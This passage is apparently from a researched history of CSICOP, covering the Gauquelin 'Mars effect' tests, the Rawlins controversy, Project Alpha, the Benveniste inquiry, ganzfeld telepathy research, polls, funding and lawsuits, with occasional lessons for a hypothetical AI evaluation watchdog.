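They then argued that the whole result depended on one champion, because it would not have been significant if one more had been born outside the key sectors. Kammann replied that a significance test applies to the data a researcher has, and that the Gauquelins could just as well ask what would happen with one more champion born inside them. The article also left out the 2,088 champions in the original sample. Four years later Abell and Kurtz conceded that the effect in that group "would seem to be statistically significant".

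Some of the trio's objections were better. The Gauquelins had not drawn their 303 champions at random, as Zelen's plan required. They had used every champion from Paris, but elsewhere only those from the chief towns. All the ordinary people in their Paris sample came from one of the city's twenty districts, which Kurtz and his colleagues learned only later. In the 1977 article, the trio concluded that a reader who had thought the effect very unlikely should now think it somewhat less unlikely, but need not accept it. Beauregard set out this kind of reasoning in *Zetetic Scholar*, and they could have kept it while admitting that the Gauquelins had passed the test.

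Elizabeth Scott, a statistician at Berkeley, had told all three about the errors before they published. She telephoned them to say that the discussion might mislead readers, and in April 1978 she asked them to print a short note explaining their mistake. Kammann reports that neither she nor Michel Gauquelin could get space in *The Humanist*, which Kurtz edited.

### The American test

Kurtz, Zelen and Abell met Michel Gauquelin in July 1977 and planned a test with new data. Two researchers, Frank Dolce and Germain Harnden, chose the names from directories of American athletes so that Kurtz, Zelen and Abell would not influence the selection. Twenty-one states refused to supply birth times because of a new privacy law, and Kurtz's team had to make three rounds of requests.

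Kurtz had asked Rawlins to do the astronomical calculations. To help keep his own views from influencing them, Rawlins hired a friend who was sympathetic to astrology to work out the time zones, and didn't tell her that Gauquelin was involved.

The final sample had 408 athletes. Mars was in a key sector for 55 of them, or 13.5 percent. Kurtz and his colleagues gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.2 to 16.8 percent, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. The interval just included the 16.7 percent expected by simple chance and was well below the Gauquelins' 21.6 percent. Rawlins put the odds against such a low result at over 10,000 to one if the effect were real, in his *Report on the U.S. Test of the Gauquelins' "Mars Effect"*, printed beside their report in the *Skeptical Inquirer* for winter 1979–80.

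The Gauquelins objected that the sample contained too few great athletes. They had maintained since 1960 that the effect showed up only among the very best, and Michel Gauquelin had told the Americans so at the 1977 meeting. Only five of the 93 players they counted in professional football's Hall of Fame appeared in the sample, and three of the 163 in baseball's. The rates in the three rounds of data collection seemed to support them:

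| Round | Athletes | In key sectors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | 25 | 19.5% |
| Second | 197 | 24 | 12% |
| Third | 83 | 6 | 7% |

If all three groups came from the same population, chance would produce differences this large about three times in a hundred. That is suggestive, but people noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, the same weakness critics had found in the regional split.

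Some critics suspected Kurtz of manipulating the sample. Rawlins, who by then had no reason to protect him, vouched for the selection. Nobody could have picked athletes by the position of Mars without first calculating it, and Kurtz, Zelen and Abell had not managed to calculate it before they gave Rawlins the data. But Rawlins also recalled that Kurtz wanted the running score by telephone, and groaned on hearing that it was 22 percent after about 120 names. That figure is slightly too high, since only 25 of the first 128 athletes scored, and Rawlins was writing from memory. If his story is broadly right, though, Kurtz knew how the test was going while he was in charge of collecting more data.

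Suitbert Ertel, a German psychologist who defended the Mars effect, reanalyzed the American data in 1993. He thought deliberate manipulation very improbable and suspected that Kurtz's standards had slipped as the easy names ran out. The share of basketball players rose from 22 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the second and 71 percent in the third. Michel Gauquelin had asked the Americans to leave basketball players out because they had given the poorest results in Europe.

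Rawlins pointed out in his report that both sides had selected the data that suited them. The Gauquelins chose the most famous American athletes and found a Mars effect, while Kurtz and his colleagues used other criteria and found none. Neither side could have done this if they had agreed beforehand, in writing, on who counted as a champion.

### Rawlins and the charge of a cover-up

Rawlins had spent 1978 trying to get the errors in the *Humanist* article corrected. That December he raised the matter at a Council meeting in Washington, and in January 1979 he sent a five-page memo to the Council and most of the Fellows, complaining of a "coverup". The Council did not re-elect him in December 1979 and gave his seat to Abell. In October 1980 it also removed him as a Fellow, by six votes to one with two members not voting. The ballot asked members to add a new Fellow in Rawlins's place, and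 Abell said he had not realized he was voting anyone out.

Rawlins made his case publicly in *sTARBABY*, published in October 1981 in *Fate*, a magazine friendly to the paranormal. He accused Kurtz, Zelen and Abell of a "bait-and-switch". He said they had challenged the Gauquelins to test ordinary people, then attacked the data on the champions when the result went against them. He treated Abell's letter of April 1977 as proof that they had known the truth more than six months before they published. Kammann thought the letter was weaker evidence, because Abell also asked in it what Zelen had seen in the data.

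Klass, the UFO investigator on the Council, wrote the longest reply, *Crybaby* (Klass, 1991). *Fate* refused to print it, CSICOP sold copies, and other skeptics circulated it online ten years later. Klass argued that there could have been no cover-up, because Kurtz had given the Gauquelins nearly six pages of *The Humanist* for their results and had not altered their data. He attributed the whole complaint to Rawlins's wounded pride that Kurtz had chosen Abell instead of him to speak on astrology at a press conference. He also listed other reasons for getting rid of Rawlins. Rawlins had written to the president of the University of Toronto on CSICOP's letterhead, without asking anyone, to complain about an astrology conference. He had accused Truzzi of involvement with the Church of Satan, and he had cashed a $350 check for travel to a Council meeting that he then skipped, although CSICOP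 owed him $230 for an earlier trip.

These complaints were serious, and several people who agreed with Rawlins about the statistics found him impossible to work with. But they don't bear on whether the article was wrong. Lippard (1992), in *Mars Effect (Re: "Crybaby")*, pointed out that Klass had answered a charge of hiding data, whereas Rawlins had charged that the authors misrepresented what the data meant and then refused to correct it. Jan Willem Nienhuys, a Dutch skeptic, replied that a "raving jerk" had exposed a cover-up "not of data, but of people's sillyness".

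Kammann at first assumed Rawlins was exaggerating. After spending hours on four years of published statistics, he decided the errors were worse than Rawlins had described. In December 1981 he resigned as a Fellow and sent the Council a 28-page report, asking it to pass copies to the other Fellows. Instead, a CSICOP bulletin mentioned two months later that he had sent a "lengthy letter".

Kammann did not think the three authors had set out to deceive anyone. In his account, which took seven months of research, Zelen noticed the odd-looking regional figures, concluded that the Gauquelins' sample was biased, and from then on gave weight to whatever confirmed it. Once the three believed the data were bad, they thought critics of their statistics were missing the point. Kammann found this a convincing explanation for some of the errors, but not all of them.

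In July 1982, for example, Abell argued in *Psychology Today* that the rate for the 303 champions, 21.8 percent, was suspiciously close to the 21.6 percent for the whole sample. He called the match "improbably good". Zelen had calculated a small probability for it, but this meant little because he had picked the pair after seeing the results, and any set of results contains many pairs of numbers that might happen to agree or disagree. Three months before the article appeared, Abell had privately admitted most of the trio's errors in a 71-page statement. The magazine's readers saw only the accusation, though the issue may have gone to press before he made the statement.

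In a private letter in March 1982, Hyman told Kammann that he, Gardner, Randi and Frazier all agreed with Rawlins about the science. A few months earlier, all four had signed a Council statement that there had been no cover-up and that Rawlins's latest article contained "many demonstrably false and defamatory claims". These positions can be reconciled, because Rawlins had made many other accusations. But readers of the *Skeptical Inquirer* would not have guessed that four of the nine signers agreed with Rawlins on the main scientific point.

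Hyman regarded the mistakes as normal slips that a scientific journal's referees would have caught. That is a fair defense of the trio, but *The Humanist* had no system of referees. When they repeated their regional analysis in the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1979, the magazine printed it even though Hyman had criticized it in his referee's report.

In spring 1983, five and a half years after the original article, the *Skeptical Inquirer* published "The Abell-Kurtz-Zelen 'Mars Effect' Experiments: A Reappraisal". Abell, who died that October, had written it and pushed it through to publication. Lippard judges that the authors "come clean on the scientific issues", although they did not mention that the control test had removed the Comité Para's only reason for rejecting its own positive result. Michel Gauquelin wrote to thank them.

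### Was there a Mars effect?

Mars probably has no influence on who becomes a great athlete. Kammann remarked that it exerts less pull on a newborn baby than the furniture in the room, and it is hard to see why any influence would skip good athletes and affect only great ones. But the data needed an explanation, and the search for one went on for decades.

Ertel pooled the birth data for 4,391 athletes and measured their fame by counting how often each appeared in 21 reference works. In 1988 he reported that the more famous the athletes were, the more often they had been born with Mars in a key sector, as the Gauquelins had claimed. The *Skeptical Inquirer* rejected the paper after unfavorable reviews, so he published it in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*. In 1992 the *Skeptical Inquirer* printed a shorter article by him, with a dissent from Kurtz.

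A French skeptics' committee had meanwhile started a new test, following a protocol it published with Michel Gauquelin in 1982. It collected data on more than 1,000 French champions and found no Mars effect. Gauquelin wrote to the committee about discrepancies between its list of athletes and his own, but he died in 1991, before the results appeared.

In 1997 Kurtz, Nienhuys and Ranjit Sandhu argued in *Is the "Mars Effect" Genuine?* that the Gauquelins' original data suffered from biased selection. Among 2,088 champions, about 452 had Mars in a key sector, some 93 more than the 359 or so expected by chance. Deciding who counts as a champion takes judgment, and if the person deciding already knew the birth times, a small, unconscious preference in borderline cases could produce a surplus of that size. Ertel and his co-author Kenneth Irving did not accept that this explained the effect away,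 and were still arguing with Nienhuys about it in 1998.

In 2002, Geoffrey Dean, who has spent decades testing astrological claims, proposed instead that about 3 percent of parents had misreported their children's birth times to suit the astrological ideas of the day. If so, the pattern the Gauquelins found in the records was real, but parents had created it. Ertel disputed this too.

The American and French tests are the strongest evidence against the effect, because someone other than the Gauquelins collected the data for both. The Comité Para's Belgian result still counts in its favor. On balance the skeptics seem to have been right about Mars, and Rawlins's suspicion in 1975 that the fault lay in the choice of champions has held up well. But in 1977 Kurtz, Zelen and Abell had no good evidence of biased selection. Their conclusion was probably correct, but they defended it with arguments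 that their opponents could prove wrong.

### Rules for the next test

Zelen published his test in advance and stated roughly how to read the outcome, but he didn't specify how many champions the test needed, whether women counted, or what each side would concede if it lost. After the American test, Rawlins advised CSICOP to ask claimants for their loopholes beforehand. An AI watchdog following this advice would agree with the developer in advance on the model version, the number of tasks and the score that would count as confirmation. It would also ask what excuses the developer might offer for a poor score, such as badly worded prompts or too little computing time, which are the likely equivalents of the complaint that the athletes were not famous enough.

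A benchmark needs enough questions for the same reason that Zelen's test needed enough champions. If a model would get 80 percent right in the long run, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard error of four percentage points. A watchdog that used such a test to refute a claim of 84 percent would repeat Zelen's mistake, because the sample is too small to reliably distinguish 80 percent from 84 percent.

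It also matters who does the analysis. In 1976 Abell promised that a "disinterested and competent committee of scientists" would referee the control test, but no such committee ever did. Kurtz was a party to the dispute, edited the magazine that reported it and chaired the organization whose reputation depended on the outcome. A watchdog could have one person run the test and another score the answers. The scorer would have no stake in the result and wouldn't know which developer's model produced which answers.

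Kurtz deserves credit for printing the Gauquelins' results when they went against him, but he would not print Scott's note about an error Kurtz himself had made, or a short paper Rawlins sent him two months before the 1977 article appeared. A watchdog's rules would therefore have to cover its own mistakes as well as the developers' successes. If it wrongly reported that a model had failed, the developer could reasonably expect a correction in the same place, and much sooner than the Gauquelins, who waited until 1983.

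## What did CSICOP do after it gave up its own research, and did it work?

In October 1981 CSICOP's Executive Council stated that the Committee would not conduct research itself. Frazier explained in the *History of CSICOP* that it would encourage other people to test claims, act as a clearinghouse for investigators, and publish some of their results in the *Skeptical Inquirer*. Members could still run tests as individuals. Every issue of the magazine carried a notice that the articles gave their authors' views and not necessarily the Committee's.

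Frazier compared this with how scientific societies work. The American Physical Society seldom runs experiments, but its members do, in their own laboratories. Hansen rejected the comparison in 2001, because scientific societies publish refereed journals for specialists and usually elect their leaders, and CSICOP did neither. Most members of a physics society also do physics for a living, whereas very few of CSICOP's members studied the paranormal for a living, so the Committee had no large body of researchers to leave the work to.

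The Council's reasons for acting when it did are less certain. Hansen connects the policy with the quarrel over the Mars effect, and the dates fit. Rawlins's exposé reached readers in mid-August, and Lippard's chronology lists a CSICOP meeting in Toronto on October 2 to discuss the affair. But the chronology has no entry for the policy, and Frazier wrote that the policy statement formalized what the Committee already did.

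Another piece of evidence suggests that the policy was a response to the Mars affair. In March 1981, months before Rawlins published, Abell told the historian Patrick Curry that the work on Gauquelin had been a "personal experiment" and not a CSICOP project. Truzzi later circulated a 1978 Kurtz column that he thought proved the Committee's involvement. A rule against sponsoring research would prevent future disputes over whether a study was CSICOP's. The Mars affair was probably the main reason for the policy, but this is an inference from timing and motive.

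### Criticism without risk

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Harry Collins thought a policy of doing no research made tactical sense. In a 1984 study of CSICOP, they argued that it judged parapsychologists by a "canonical model" of science, the textbook picture in which a competent experiment gives a clear answer that anyone can repeat. Scientists working on a disputed question have to argue about which experiments were competent and what an odd result means. A critic can go on demanding the textbook standard if he never does such work himself, since anyone who does will sooner or later fall short of it. In a passage Hansen quotes, Pinch and Collins wrote that only organizations that stayed out of controversial science could use CSICOP's tactics "in complete safety".

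The Mars affair supports them. When Rawlins attacked the Committee's handling of the statistics, the Council replied that in science such difficulties are "not only common they are expected". Parapsychologists could have said the same about their own mistakes. Abell's experience seems to have changed how he saw the problem. In 1982 he wrote that the Gauquelins could not prove they had not cheated, "and we have no way of proving that we did not."

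Over eight years Kurtz taught a university course on the paranormal four times, and more than 250 students ran nearly 100 tests of psychic and other claims. He recalled in 2001 that none gave a positive result and that he had never published the findings. He would probably not have accepted unpublished experiments as evidence from a parapsychologist. If he used the conventional 5 percent standard of significance, about five of 100 tests should have come out positive by chance, and the probability of getting none was below 1 percent. Either the tests were too informal for that standard or Kurtz misremembered some of them.

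Still, a criticism can be sound even if the critic has never run an experiment. In *Parapsychology's Past Eight Years* (1984), Alcock pointed out that parapsychologists were finding "psi", their word for psychic influence, almost everywhere they looked. It seemed to work at any distance, backward in time, and on people who did not know they were in an experiment. In one study, cockroaches apparently influenced a random device to give them more electric shocks than expected by chance, and the experimenter wondered whether his own dislike of cockroaches was responsible.

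Alcock thought that an effect that appeared under all conditions was more likely to come from faults in the experiments. He asked parapsychologists to name a situation in which psi never appears, which was a fair request and required no laboratory. He also mistakenly called the rejection of a true chance hypothesis a "Type Two error", when statisticians call it Type One.

CSICOP later resumed testing, and a dispute of the kind Pinch and Collins described soon followed. In 2004 Hyman, the psychologist Richard Wiseman and the journalist Andrew Skolnick tested Natasha Demkina for CSICOP and a sister organization. Demkina, a Russian teenager, said she could see inside people's bodies. She had to match seven medical descriptions to seven volunteers. Both sides had agreed beforehand that she would pass with five correct matches, and she got four. Someone guessing would get four or more about once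 in 55 attempts, so critics, including the Nobel physicist Brian Josephson, complained that the pass mark was too high. The testers could at least reply that they had set the mark in advance, which Zelen had not done for the Mars test.

Pinch and Collins were right about the incentive. An AI watchdog should therefore sometimes publish a test of its own, with the data, even if it mostly criticizes other people's tests. Developers could then hold it to the standard it applies to them.

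### Two magicians in St. Louis

Randi did some of the best-known work associated with CSICOP after 1981, but none of it was formally the Committee's research. His most famous investigation, Project Alpha, began before CSICOP gave up its own research. In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave $500,000 to Washington University in St. Louis for a psychical research laboratory under the physicist Peter Phillips. Randi wrote to Phillips with a list of precautions against trickery and offered to help. He also arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer as psychics.

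Randi described the two young men's methods in the *Skeptical Inquirer* in 1983. The researchers tied paper labels to spoons and measured how far each was bent. The young men switched the labels, so a spoon's second measurement differed from its first although nobody had bent it. When the researchers stapled pictures inside envelopes, the young men pulled out the staples, looked, and put the staples back through the same holes. Randi had told them to confess if anyone asked directly whether they were cheating, but by his account nobody asked.

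In August 1981 the laboratory showed videotapes of the pair at a meeting of parapsychologists, and Randi and others pointed out the opportunities for trickery. Phillips then tightened his controls, and the young men could do very little. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983, and the laboratory closed in 1985.

The hoax showed that well-funded scientists could miss simple tricks, even after a magician had warned them what to look for. It did not show how often other supposed psychics cheat. Phillips also deserves credit for listening to criticism and adding controls that worked in his later sessions. His side said that the early sessions were exploratory and that it had never claimed proof.

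Critics also objected to the deception. Randi had used up researchers' time and a donor's money, and had given parapsychologists a reason to distrust any skeptic who offered to help. The parapsychologist Dean Radin was still complaining about the hoax on a skeptics' mailing list in 1987, according to Lippard, and Randi wrote to him to defend it. An AI watchdog could work undercover more easily and with less deceit by paying for a developer's public product like any other customer. This would guard against the developer giving a known tester special treatment.

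### A week in Benveniste's laboratory

In June 1988 the journal *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues that seemed to support homeopathy. They had exposed a type of white blood cell to an antibody that makes the cell release its contents, and reported that the antibody still had an effect at dilutions as high as 10¹²⁰. If a liter of solution contains one mole of a substance, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules, diluting it by a factor of just 10²⁴ leaves, on average, less than one molecule per liter.

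*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, had agreed to publish on condition that he could send investigators. He went himself in July, with Randi and Walter Stewart, an American scientist who investigated research misconduct. They first watched the staff repeat the experiment, and the early runs supported Benveniste's claim. The visitors then coded the tubes so that the people preparing the samples and counting the cells could not tell which contained the diluted antibody. They sealed the key in an envelope and taped it to the laboratory ceiling. In the three runs under these conditions, the effect disappeared.

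The visitors also reported that the laboratory had played down experiments that did not work, and that a homeopathic company was paying the salaries of two of the paper's authors. Maddox published their findings in *Nature* that month under a headline calling the effect a delusion. Benveniste replied in the same issue, comparing the visit to a witch hunt and objecting that none of the three visitors was an immunologist.

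Much of the criticism concerned Randi. Collins had warned in 1983 against letting magicians control scientific procedures, because their profession valued secrecy. Hansen, drawing on Benveniste and others sympathetic to the paranormal, says Randi disrupted the laboratory with his showmanship and hinted publicly at fraud. In a later talk, Randi imitated Benveniste's mannerisms and mocked "French science", which offended many in the audience. In 1989 the *Skeptical Inquirer* itself published an article in which Elie Shneour called some of the criticism "careless" and saw a "preconceived bias" that the data were fraudulent.

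The coded tubes provided the strongest evidence, which did not depend on Randi's manners or anyone's motives. A magician's experience helped keep the code secure. But Maddox had published the original paper, led the inquiry and printed the verdict, which is more power than one person should have in a dispute. He got into the laboratory because Benveniste wanted to publish in *Nature*. CSICOP had no such leverage, and an AI watchdog would have none over a developer that wanted nothing from it.

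### Pressure on newspapers and television

CSICOP was pressing the media to change their coverage well before it gave up research. In August 1977 it accused *Reader's Digest* of "a serious act of journalistic imbalance" over an article on psychic phenomena. The next year, the magazine reprinted a piece about CSICOP's concerns under the title "UFOs! Horoscopes! (And Other Nonsense)". Frazier saw the reprint as making amends. The *Washington Star* thought CSICOP was overreacting and compared its campaign to "the machine gunning of butterflies".

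That November CSICOP complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about *Exploring the Unknown*, a two-hour NBC program on psychic phenomena. The complaint relied on the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. The FCC rejected the complaint, and CSICOP challenged the decision in federal court. The complaint still got considerable press coverage. An American AI watchdog could not file a similar complaint, because the FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

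A campaign against newspaper horoscopes lasted much longer. In 1975 Kurtz had proposed a label warning that an astrology column "may be dangerous to your health". The Committee later settled on a milder statement that the columns had no scientific basis and people should read them only for entertainment. In the mid-1980s it put out a press release and then wrote to every newspaper in the United States. Six carried a disclaimer in 1986 and 33 in 1990, by the *Skeptical Inquirer*'s counts. Kurtz put the figure at about sixty in 2001, when the country had roughly 1,500 daily newspapers, so the campaign had persuaded at most about 4 percent of them.

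CSICOP's request that newspapers print a disclaimer with their horoscopes was modest and easy to grant. But readers enjoyed horoscopes, and CSICOP could offer newspapers nothing in return for printing a notice that made one of their features look silly. Nobody seems to have tested whether the disclaimers changed what readers believed.

The Committee asked newspapers to stop printing unsupported claims, but it did not always check its own statements to the press. In 1977 the *New York Times* reporter Boyce Rensberger attributed to it a claim that some 200 people were known to have killed themselves after unfavorable horoscopes or other predictions. Hansen looked for evidence of this and found that the Committee had never published any.

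CSICOP also cultivated the journalists who covered it. It gave Rensberger its Responsibility in Journalism award and made Leon Jaroff, an editor at *Time*, a Fellow. Jaroff wrote an article for *Time* about Randi's debunking, with a full-page picture of Randi. Praising good reporting isn't improper, but readers of a story about CSICOP could reasonably want to know if the writer belonged to it.

### What Hyman and Honorton agreed on

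Hyman tried a different approach with Charles Honorton, a leading parapsychologist. They disagreed about the ganzfeld experiment, which supposedly made telepathy easier by shutting out ordinary sensations. A receiver lay back with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and soft noise in headphones. In another room, a sender concentrated on a randomly chosen picture. Afterward the receiver usually looked at four pictures and tried to pick the one the sender had seen, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

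Hyman presented an early critique in 1982 at the Society for Psychical Research's centenary conference in Cambridge, England. Some psychical researchers there were already critical of their own field. One speaker showed slides of objects that had supposedly moved by psychic force inside a sort of fish tank. According to a report in the *Skeptical Inquirer*, Tony Cornell of the society then showed a very funny film of how someone could fake such effects.

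In 1985 Hyman and Honorton published rival analyses of the same group of studies in the *Journal of Parapsychology*. Hyman found many flaws, including poor randomization and ordinary clues that the receiver could have picked up. In some studies, the receiver handled the same print the sender had held and might have noticed fingerprints or creases. Honorton argued that these flaws did not explain the results. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, commenting on 28 of the studies, estimated a hit rate of about one in three.

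In 1986 Hyman and Honorton published a joint statement. Hyman conceded that the studies showed an overall effect that neither selective reporting nor a choice among many analyses could reasonably explain. Honorton agreed that a final verdict had to wait for stricter experiments by a wider range of investigators. They still disagreed about whether the existing studies were evidence of psi.

They also set out the requirements for a sound experiment. Researchers should prevent any ordinary clue from reaching the receiver, guard against fraud, choose the pictures by a properly tested random method, decide on their statistical tests in advance, and document the whole procedure. Anyone who later claimed success or failure would have to meet conditions that a critic and a proponent had both accepted.

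Honorton had already begun a series of experiments in which a computer chose and displayed the pictures and video clips. He died in 1992, and the psychologist Daryl Bem published the results in 1994 with Honorton as co-author. The hit rate over 329 sessions was 32 percent, about three standard errors above chance (one standard error was 2.4 percentage points). Hyman replied that the hit rate rose with the number of times a clip had already been a target, which suggested to him that some flaw remained.

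Other laboratories had mixed results. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 newer studies and found no significant effect. In 2001 Bem and two colleagues added ten more and found a significant overall hit rate of 30 percent. They thought the unsuccessful studies had departed from the standard procedure. In 2010 Lance Storm and two colleagues reported a hit rate of 32 percent in 1,498 sessions from studies published between 1997 and 2008. Hyman objected that combining studies after the fact was no substitute for an experiment that independent researchers could repeat at will.

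The agreement did not settle whether telepathy exists. Most psychologists still doubt it, partly because no laboratory has a procedure that reliably produces the effect and partly because it conflicts with much else that scientists know. But Hyman and Honorton ruled out some explanations and improved the next experiments. Neither a hoax nor a press release had done that without making enemies. Science Musings (1986) said CSICOP had two aims: to improve paranormal research through constructive criticism and to debunk false claims. The joint statement is the best example of the first aim.

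This method needs an opponent who will supply data and accept some criticism, and it is slow. Twelve years passed between Hyman's critique at Cambridge and the publication of the automated experiments in a leading psychology journal. An AI watchdog and a developer could likewise write a joint statement on how to test a disputed claim, but the developer might replace the model before they finish.

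### Did CSICOP change what people believed?

CSICOP reached a large audience. The *Skeptical Inquirer*'s circulation had passed 50,000 by 2001, when the *Journal of Parapsychology*'s was 757, though Hansen noted a plateau around 1990. Kurtz at one time appeared on five to ten radio or television programs a week, and Randi had been on the *Tonight* show at least 32 times by 1988. Several dozen journalists covered the 1994 conference in Seattle.

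These figures measure attention, but they are poor evidence of whether CSICOP changed anyone's mind, because 83 percent of the magazine's readers had a college degree and many readers probably subscribed because they already agreed with it. Readership could even have grown because interest in the paranormal was growing and alarming more skeptics.

Opinion polls are more direct evidence of whether CSICOP's later work succeeded. The table gives the percentage of American adults who told Gallup they believed in each of four things.

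| Belief | 1990 | 2001 | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrology | 25 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Telepathy | 36 | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Clairvoyance | 26 | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Ghosts | 25 | 38 | 32 | 39 |

The polls do not show a general decline in belief in the paranormal. Because of sampling error, two polls of 1,000 people each must differ by about four points before the change is likely to be real. Belief in astrology, which CSICOP opposed from the beginning, did not clearly change in 35 years. Belief in telepathy fell, while belief in ghosts rose considerably.

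That does not prove CSICOP failed. Belief might have risen further without it, since these were also the years of cable television, *The X-Files* and the internet. The polls in the table also begin fourteen years after the Committee's founding. To measure its effect, we would need to compare people who heard from it with similar people who did not. CSICOP could have done this with its disclaimer campaign by writing to a random half of the newspapers first and then surveying readers of both groups. An AI watchdog could test its influence in the same way, for example by sending corrections to randomly chosen news outlets and checking whether their later stories were more accurate.

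CSICOP's leaders made fairly modest claims when they discussed particular cases. Alcock listed several reputations that had collapsed by 1984, including that of the Dutch psychic detective Gerard Croiset, whom a journalist had exposed in the *Skeptical Inquirer*. He gave Randi much of the credit for parapsychologists' loss of faith in Geller. But he thought that "many or all" of these collapses would have happened without CSICOP, and that its real contribution was giving critics a community and a place to publish. Kurtz admitted in 2001 that skeptics could thoroughly refute a claim in one generation and see it return in the next. The new popularity of mediums and miracles surprised him.

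The Committee may have had more influence among scientists. Hansen cites the sociologist James McClenon, who found that most elite scientists formed their opinions of parapsychology from newspaper reports. A group that influenced reporters could therefore influence scientists too. In 1987 a report by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found "no scientific justification" for believing in psychic phenomena. *Disciplining Heterodoxy, Circumventing Discipline* (Hess, 1992) notes that Hyman and Alcock took part. Parapsychologists complained that the council's committee had tried to suppress a favorable paper it had commissioned from Rosenthal, and they expected the report to damage their funding.

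Hess, an anthropologist, spoke with twenty American researchers at a parapsychology conference in 1990, and thirteen reported some prejudice because of their interest in the subject. He did not set out to measure how common such treatment was, and his interviews do not show that CSICOP caused it. Psychologists had been hostile to psychical research for decades before CSICOP was founded in 1976.

### A public relations campaign?

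Hansen concluded in 1992 that CSICOP had given up scientific research for "an extended public relations campaign". He pointed to CSICOP's 1987 manual for local groups, which had seventeen pages on the media and public relations and three on scientific investigation. For an explanation of the scientific method, the manual referred readers to a book by Kurtz on religion and the paranormal.

Frazier argued in CSICOP's defense that public education had always been one of its official purposes. Its mission statement promised to encourage critical investigation and to give scientists and the public "factual information about the results". Kurtz and most of his colleagues had seen from the start that a small group could have wide influence only through the media. Nobody had concealed this plan, though a few university scientists in CSICOP disliked the publicity.

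This is a good answer to the complaint that CSICOP spent its time on journalists, since correcting the press is useful. It is a weaker answer to another of Hansen's complaints, that the *Skeptical Inquirer* gave little attention to papers in orthodox scientific journals that reported evidence for psi. Magazine editors who promise readers the results of research should include the strongest results on the other side and explain what they think is wrong with them.

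Some people at CSICOP came to share part of this criticism. Lippard (1993) reported in *The proper role of skeptical organizations* that Kurtz opened the previous year's conference by suggesting that skeptics had perhaps put too much emphasis on doubt and not enough on inquiry.

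## Who paid for CSICOP, who sued it, and what would an AI watchdog face?

*The Humanist* sponsored CSICOP at its founding, and Kurtz arranged its first funding. According to Frazier's *History of CSICOP*, subscriptions and donations were its only income after it became independent, and it was always short of funds. Kurtz never took a salary from it.

Favorable publicity brought CSICOP money. In February 1982, Douglas Hofstadter used his *Scientific American* column to compare the *Skeptical Inquirer* with the *National Enquirer*, and Frazier credited the column with thousands of new subscriptions.

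CSICOP also raised money for a building to share with Kurtz's humanist council. Hansen found that by spring 1991 supporters had given $333,000 of the $420,000 needed, and that there were plans to raise another $1.5 million for a much larger building. Yet a Texas skeptic reported that at the convention that May, Kurtz warned that the Committee might not survive until the next one. Hansen linked the warning to the cost of the Committee's lawsuits.

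Later figures cover a larger group of organizations. When CITY Magazine (2002) interviewed Kurtz, his whole enterprise had an annual budget of $11 million and 75 employees in the United States. The enterprise included eight magazines and Prometheus Books, which published about 100 titles a year, so the $11 million is a poor guide to CSICOP's own budget.

The Center for Inquiry, CSICOP's present parent organization, reported unaudited revenue of $6.7 million in its *Progress Report 2024* (2024). Private donations supplied 84 percent of it, and magazines brought in 10.2 percent, or about $680,000. The *Skeptical Inquirer*'s circulation was 22,718, less than half its level in the early 2000s.

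### What readers' money bought

This kind of funding protected CSICOP from the people it investigated, since they had no grants to cancel. But subscribers could leave if the magazine bored or offended them, and an exposed fraud was easier to sell to skeptics than a long, fair account of the best evidence for telepathy.

Appeals to donors also favored alarm and large claims. In March 1985 the Executive Council signed a fund-raising letter warning that belief in the paranormal was growing and that "the dangers to our society are real". Another letter, in September 1987, called the *Skeptical Inquirer* the world's only major periodical to examine paranormal claims scientifically. That was misleading, because parapsychologists had been publishing refereed journals for decades, though Hansen, who quotes both letters, had reason to mind the omission.

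Some of CSICOP's leaders earned money from the audience it built. Kurtz's publishing house, Prometheus, reportedly grew by an average of 25 percent a year in the 1980s. Gardner was one of its most prolific authors, and Randi got speaking and performing work through local skeptics' groups. Hansen complained that *Skeptical Inquirer* writers criticized the financial motives of people who promoted the paranormal, while the magazine rarely mentioned Kurtz's position at Prometheus. This income does not show that the books were wrong, but the magazine could easily have disclosed the connection beside each review of a Prometheus book.

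### Lawsuits against local skeptics

CSICOP's legal troubles began with the local groups. John Merrell, a co-founder of the Northwest Skeptics, sent press packages to news agencies accusing the psychic Noreen Renier of misleading the public with fraudulent claims. She sued him for libel, and a jury awarded her $25,000. *Renier slapped*, an article in the Virginia newspaper The Hook about a later stage of the dispute, called this the only known case of a psychic beating a detractor in court.

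The date of Renier's lawsuit is uncertain. The Hook's *Strange feud* (2007) puts it in 1982, but Merrell dated events in the dispute to 1985 in a comment on that article. Gary Posner, a physician who led the Tampa Bay Skeptics, wrote that Renier told him about her recent victory in October 1986, so 1982 is probably too early.

In 1992 Renier and Merrell reached a settlement in which each promised not to disparage the other in the media. She called him a liar in her 2005 memoir, and this time he sued her. A federal judge ruled in November 2006 that she had broken the agreement, and in April 2007 awarded Merrell $39,558 for legal fees, though his fees for that suit alone had passed $48,000. No court had ruled in two decades of litigation on whether Renier had any powers, and Merrell offered to forgive the debt if she would take a test of them.

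In a second case, Gharith Pendragon began a legal fight with the Hawaii Skeptics in 1986, alleging that he had lost teaching positions because of pressure from the group. He also named CSICOP in his suit. The case ended in a settlement favorable to CSICOP. Hansen gave no figure for the costs but thought they must have been considerable.

In May 1987, soon after CSICOP began describing the local groups as independent, its newsletter carried an article titled "Dealing with a Libel Lawsuit". It suggested that the groups consider buying libel insurance and asked them to contact CSICOP if anyone sued them.

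### Two suits over Randi's remarks

The larger cases concerned things Randi had said. In 1988, in a magazine interview and a talk to the New York Area Skeptics, he accused Eldon Byrd, a friend of Geller's, of a serious crime and said Byrd was in prison. The New York group later admitted in its newsletter that this was untrue. Byrd sued Randi and CSICOP in 1989. He sought $38 million according to Frazier, or more than $30 million according to Barry Karr, CSICOP's executive director.

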